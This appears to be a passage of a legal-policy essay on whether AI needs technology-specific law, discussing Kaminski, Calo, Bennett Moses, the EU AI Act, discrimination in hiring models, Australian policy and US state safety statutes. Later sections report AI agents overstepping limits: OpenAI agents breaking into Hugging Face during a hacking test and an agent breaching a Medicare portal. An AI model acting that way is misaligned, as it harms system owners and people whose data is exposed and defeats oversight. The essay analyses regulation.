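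Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has explained more precisely how technology can upset a law without driving it. In a 2017 article she argued that a feature of a technology disrupts the law only because people have built the law in a way that makes the feature matter. *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* (2021) develops one version of this argument, using Balkin and Reva Siegel's idea that every rule assumes a typical situation, its "imagined regulatory scene". In Lessig's example of the pornography ban, the imagined scene was a shop. When people adopt a technology that changes what the actors in the scene can do, the rule may no longer achieve its goal.

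Kaminski's account is close to what Bennett Moses calls poor targeting. It is more persuasive than Jones's claim that exceptionalism could never occur, because Kaminski accepts that some laws stop working when technology changes. Kaminski attributes the failure to a poor fit between a rule and a new practice, so the same device can disrupt one law without affecting another.

In *Constructing AI Speech*, Kaminski and Jones (2024) apply the method to systems such as ChatGPT. They consider it a mistake to ask whether AI-generated text disrupts the law, because the answer depends on which law is meant. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and lawyers applying it usually picture a human speaker who means something, so it is unclear how to apply it to a chatbot, which has no human intentions. They argue that this lack of human intent does not matter in three other areas: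 the law of content moderation, which deals with platforms and networks; risk regulation, which deals with complex systems that may cause harm; and consumer protection, which deals with businesses and their customers.

This method is useful to a legislator, who can choose which body of law to extend, but it helps less when someone already has a grievance. An American defamed by a chatbot must still show that someone was at fault, even if a consumer agency could act against the company without proving intent. The method is also of limited use for deciding which construction is best, as Jones acknowledged in 2017. It can explain why American and Canadian lawyers saw the OncoMouse differently, but a third country would need some other basis for deciding whether to patent it.

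Calo has since moved towards Jones. In an interview with Hendrix (2025) about his book *Law and Technology*, published as *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, Calo said that if he still embraced any exceptionalism, it concerned the perception that technology is different "and not its actual difference". He argued that technology seems inevitable, but people could always have designed it differently or declined to use it, as the Amish often do. In a review of the book (*Book review*), Wu (2026) writes that Calo now treats it as a "myth" that new technology is too complicated or too fast-moving to govern. Wu answers that both difficulties are real, though not every government uses them as an excuse to do nothing.

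Calo's new method still begins with the technology. The analyst defines it and identifies its essential attributes, imagines how it will affect people, measures its effect on the law against a stated set of values, and recommends a response. Calo therefore keeps the order of work that Jones called viable but gives up much of the theory she attacked. In another review, *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law*, Gervais (2026) concludes from the book that careful definition matters more than speed.

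Nevada's experience with driverless cars supports that lesson. In 2011 the state passed a law that Google had requested so that it could use its cars there. According to Calo, the law applied whenever a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. This suited Google, whose computer did all the driving. Then makers of luxury cars noticed that adaptive cruise control and self-parking might also qualify, in which case their customers' cars would need special licence plates and a $10 million bond. Within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start again. Like Congress with digital tape, Nevada had acted early but written its law around a single product.

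## What the arguments imply for AI law, and where speed still matters

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more than Nevada's driverless-car law did, but it too begins with a technology, because most of its rules apply to whatever meets its definition of an "AI system". Bennett Moses thinks this is the wrong place to start. In a 2013 article, *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology*, she argued that technology is a poor "regulatory target", the thing a law is written to govern. UNSW Allens Hub's *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), a submission to the Australian government that she signed with four colleagues, applies that argument to AI. She applied it to the EU in a 2025 interview on the podcast Technology and Security, saying that governments try to define a technology and then ask what law it needs, whereas she would start with the problem they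 want to solve.

### Harms that don't fit the definition

Her main reason is that the harms people associate with AI are rarely limited to systems that fit a definition of AI. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It ran on explicit rules that people had written, so many definitions of AI would exclude it. A company can also discriminate by using ordinary statistics, or by relying on a stereotype without using a computer.

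Definitions of AI change too. At a 2025 panel, published as *AI and the Law* (Croucher, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), Bennett Moses compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2023 version depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, an idea missing from the 2019 version. She doubted that inference was what frightened people about AI in either year.

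She also invited her audience to delete the words about AI from the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Act forbids using an AI system to distort people's behaviour through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm. Without the words about AI, the ban still made sense and covered manipulation by any means. A 2005 EU directive already fills part of the gap she exposed by banning unfair commercial practices whatever the technology, but it protects only consumers dealing with businesses.

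Bennett Moses accepts laws that target a technology when the problem lies in the technology itself. When Australia banned certain techniques for cloning people, it had to define those techniques, because a ban on the existence of human clones would have covered identical twins. The submission also lists lethal autonomous weapons and biometric identification of whole crowds as cases where a technology-specific law makes sense.

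### The hiring model

Her usual example is a model that screens job applicants. If an employer's managers have favoured men and it trains the model on their past hiring decisions, the model will tend to select applicants who resemble the men they hired.

The seven steps that Bennett Moses gives law reformers work well for a hiring model. Such a model makes it possible to treat women worse without anyone intending to (step 1). Australia hardly needs a new ban on unfair hiring (step 2), since federal and state statutes already forbid it (step 3). But those statutes typically forbid decisions made "by reason of" or "on the grounds of" sex or race. That wording worked because a person made the decision, and people have reasons (step 4). It is unclear whether a model has reasons, especially if the employer has removed sex from the data and the model relies on something correlated with it, such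 as a career break (step 5).

A rejected applicant could turn to the rules on indirect discrimination, which cover apparently neutral requirements that disadvantage one sex. Having to pass the model's screening could be such a requirement. But the employer can reply that the requirement is reasonable, and according to the submission, this defence may succeed if the model is generally useful. The purpose of the statutes suggests that they should cover the case more clearly (step 6).

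The last step is to check whether the rules do anything their purpose doesn't support, and here they do. An employer that keeps sex in the data to check for bias risks a claim of direct discrimination, which has fewer exceptions. Deleting the variable is legally safer, but the model may still favour men, and the employer will find it harder to compare how men and women fare.

Bennett Moses would therefore amend the discrimination statutes to specify what testing an employer must do. The same law would cover human and machine decisions, because more and more decisions involve both, as when a manager interviews five people from a model's shortlist. Separate laws would leave lawyers arguing about whether the manager or the model caused the harm.

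Her approach still leaves legislators with a hard choice between definitions of fairness. Computer scientists have more than thirty mathematical definitions, and no system can satisfy them all. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A model that picks exactly the qualified people accepts men at a higher rate than women. If the law requires equal rates, say 40 of each, the employer has to turn away ten qualified men and accept ten unqualified women. The records used to judge who is qualified may also be biased. A human recruiter faces the same choice, which supports her case for a single law, though a recruiter can more easily avoid stating the choice.

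The AI Act deals with part of this by classing hiring systems as high-risk. Their makers must examine training data for bias and may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to correct it under strict conditions. EU discrimination law also applies. But an employer that ranks applicants with a handwritten points formula has no duty under the Act to check it for bias, even if the formula is just as unfair.

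The Australian state of Victoria is also planning rules specifically for AI. Its government announced in July 2026 that it would legislate to keep AI hiring decisions "free from bias or discrimination" (Sheard, 2026, *Why clearer rules on using AI in hiring would be a win*). At the panel, Bennett Moses had explained why such laws appeal to politicians, who can easily announce a law against something people fear but get much less credit for clarifying the wording of half a dozen discrimination statutes.

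### Models that nobody has put to use yet

Hiring suits her argument because it is an old activity with its own laws, but a general-purpose model can cause harm before anyone has chosen a use for it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Rules for banks and hospitals were no help because no bank or hospital had deployed the agents. America's general law on hacking punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission, and that intent requirement is as awkward to apply to an agent as "by reason of" is to a hiring model.

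Two American states have therefore placed duties on developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

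Bennett Moses's theory leaves room for such laws. The first of her four problems was new conduct that needs special rules, as railways did. In the interview, she described a similar worry, which she called the big issue that keeps her awake at night. Companies that train language models choose what text the models learn from, and so influence how the models describe men and women, or a war. They make that choice before any particular use of a model, and discrimination law would miss most of it. She proposed no statute, partly because she didn't want governments making the choice either.

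Liu, Maas and colleagues make the point more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*. They compare handling AI one field at a time to whack-a-mole, because the question of who is liable for an autonomous system arises for both weapons and cars. But another of their examples supports Bennett Moses's argument. Virginia, California and China legislated against deepfakes in 2019, although ordinary editing can also produce a misleading video.

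Even if special laws are justified, they have to define which models they cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that such limits soon lose their relevance, and that regulators should usually choose targets by what a system does and the consequences. It draws a comparison with genetically modified crops, which may be no riskier than crops bred by causing random mutations. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who would focus on capabilities instead. A rule based on the ability to break into defended networks would apply only to models with that ability, whatever their size.

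A threshold based on a model's capabilities would be better targeted, in Bennett Moses's sense. However, developers can measure capabilities reliably only after training, while they can estimate beforehand how much computing power they will use. The computing threshold is crude, but it helps regulators identify early which companies to watch.

### Australia relies on existing law

Australia has considered both approaches. In February 2024, *The right approach to AI regulation* (King, 2024) set out the view of the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser. The Commission thought governments should start with how people use AI, then check whether existing rules deal with the risks, and clarify or amend those rules if they don't. New rules should come last and be technology-neutral where possible. King thought it wrong-headed to regulate the design of models, because the same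 model can have risky and harmless uses.

The government first took the opposite approach. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", including human oversight and a way for people to challenge AI decisions that affected them. DataGuidance, a legal information service, noted that the guardrails would apply to general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. An Australian AI Act was one of three ways to enact them, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024). According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of one response to the consultation, the proposal also discussed accidents involving AI agents and loss of control over them.

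In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause this work and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, argued for an AI Act. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* reports that, under the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, Australia would have no standalone AI statute and would rely on existing law.

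This is only half of Bennett Moses's advice. The 2023 submission had also called on the government to amend the law on discrimination, privacy, consumer protection and official decisions. For example, some Australian statutes let a computer make an official decision and require someone to certify that it is "functioning correctly". That phrase hardly fits a system that its makers expect to be wrong in a certain share of cases. Bello y Villarino and Fraser wrote in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (March 2026) that the government had not dealt with such limitations systematically, if at all, and that courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. So an applicant whom a hiring model turned down could not learn from the case law what "by reason of" now meant.

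On 15 July 2026 the prime minister announced a new framework, with an Office of AI, standards for data centres and legislation promised for 2027. *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (2026), an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, complained that the framework gave people no way to contest an automated decision. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age, quoted the prime minister as calling it "completely unacceptable", though he considered the direct effects minor.

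Officials had written about accidents with agents 21 months before the breach, and the government then dropped the plan that dealt with them, so the breach doesn't simply show technology outrunning the law. Nobody can say whether the guardrails would have stopped an American company's agent if Parliament had enacted them in time. A duty to report incidents, like the duties in California and New York, would at least have given Australia grounds to demand to be told about the breach before September.

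### What the delay is measured to

People who say that law is too slow may mean that no law applies yet, that nobody has enforced the law that does apply, or that law arrives only after the harm. Existing law is least open to the first criticism. In the interview, Bennett Moses repeated her earlier point that a new technology is never "born into a world of legal absence".

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Congress had passed no AI statute for the purpose. But these controls were not the clear, general rules that Easterbrook preferred. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that officials had in practice created a licensing system without a law setting one up. Their wide discretion let them act quickly,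 but it also made it hard for a developer to know in advance what they would allow.

The AI Act took much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its bans began to apply in February 2025. Its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. The rules on hiring systems were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, more than six and a half years after it proposed the Act.

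Models changed a great deal over much shorter periods. In April 2026 a model first beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run, though nobody was actively defending it. The two results came about eight months apart, half the length of the postponement the Commission had proposed. Hacking ability has little to do with hiring, so the comparison doesn't show that the hiring rules will be out of date, but it is more troubling for rules on the models themselves.

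Even old law takes longer to enforce than to apply. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Courts have used foreseeability in negligence cases for generations. But four months is only the time it took to file, and the *New York Times* case suggests how long a suit against OpenAI can last after that.

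### Harm that damages cannot repair

Dickinson is untroubled by most of this. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the general tools of the common law are adequate for AI, and that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general". Dickinson writes that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. From the printing press to ChatGPT, he sees people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In his view, lawmakers acting out of fear lack the information to write good rules, and the largest companies are best placed to shape the rules they do write.

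One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a smaller platform, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. This burden on smaller platforms is a real cost of hurried legislation, but it is a weaker argument against the RAISE Act, which exempts developers with annual revenue under $500 million.

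Dickinson's faith in the common law is most convincing when a court can measure the harm in money. The prospect of paying damages can also prevent harm by giving companies a reason to avoid accidents. But that incentive weakens if the damage could exceed everything the company owns, because it cannot pay more than that, or if victims are unlikely to discover who harmed them or that anyone did. Damages can at least partly compensate an applicant whom a biased model rejected two years ago, but they cannot make stolen medical records private again or bring back a patient who died because an attack shut down a hospital's network.

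Common-law courts can order someone to stop before harm occurs, but only if a person with a right to sue learns of the danger in time and can prove it. Outsiders seldom know what a developer has seen in its own tests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help by requiring developers to publish a safety framework, which officials and courts can compare with what the developer did. Lawmakers also have to guess much less about future technology to write these duties than to write a rule on how to build a model, so Dickinson's argument about ignorant lawmakers is weaker here. But incident reports come too late to prevent the incidents they describe, and neither state requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model.
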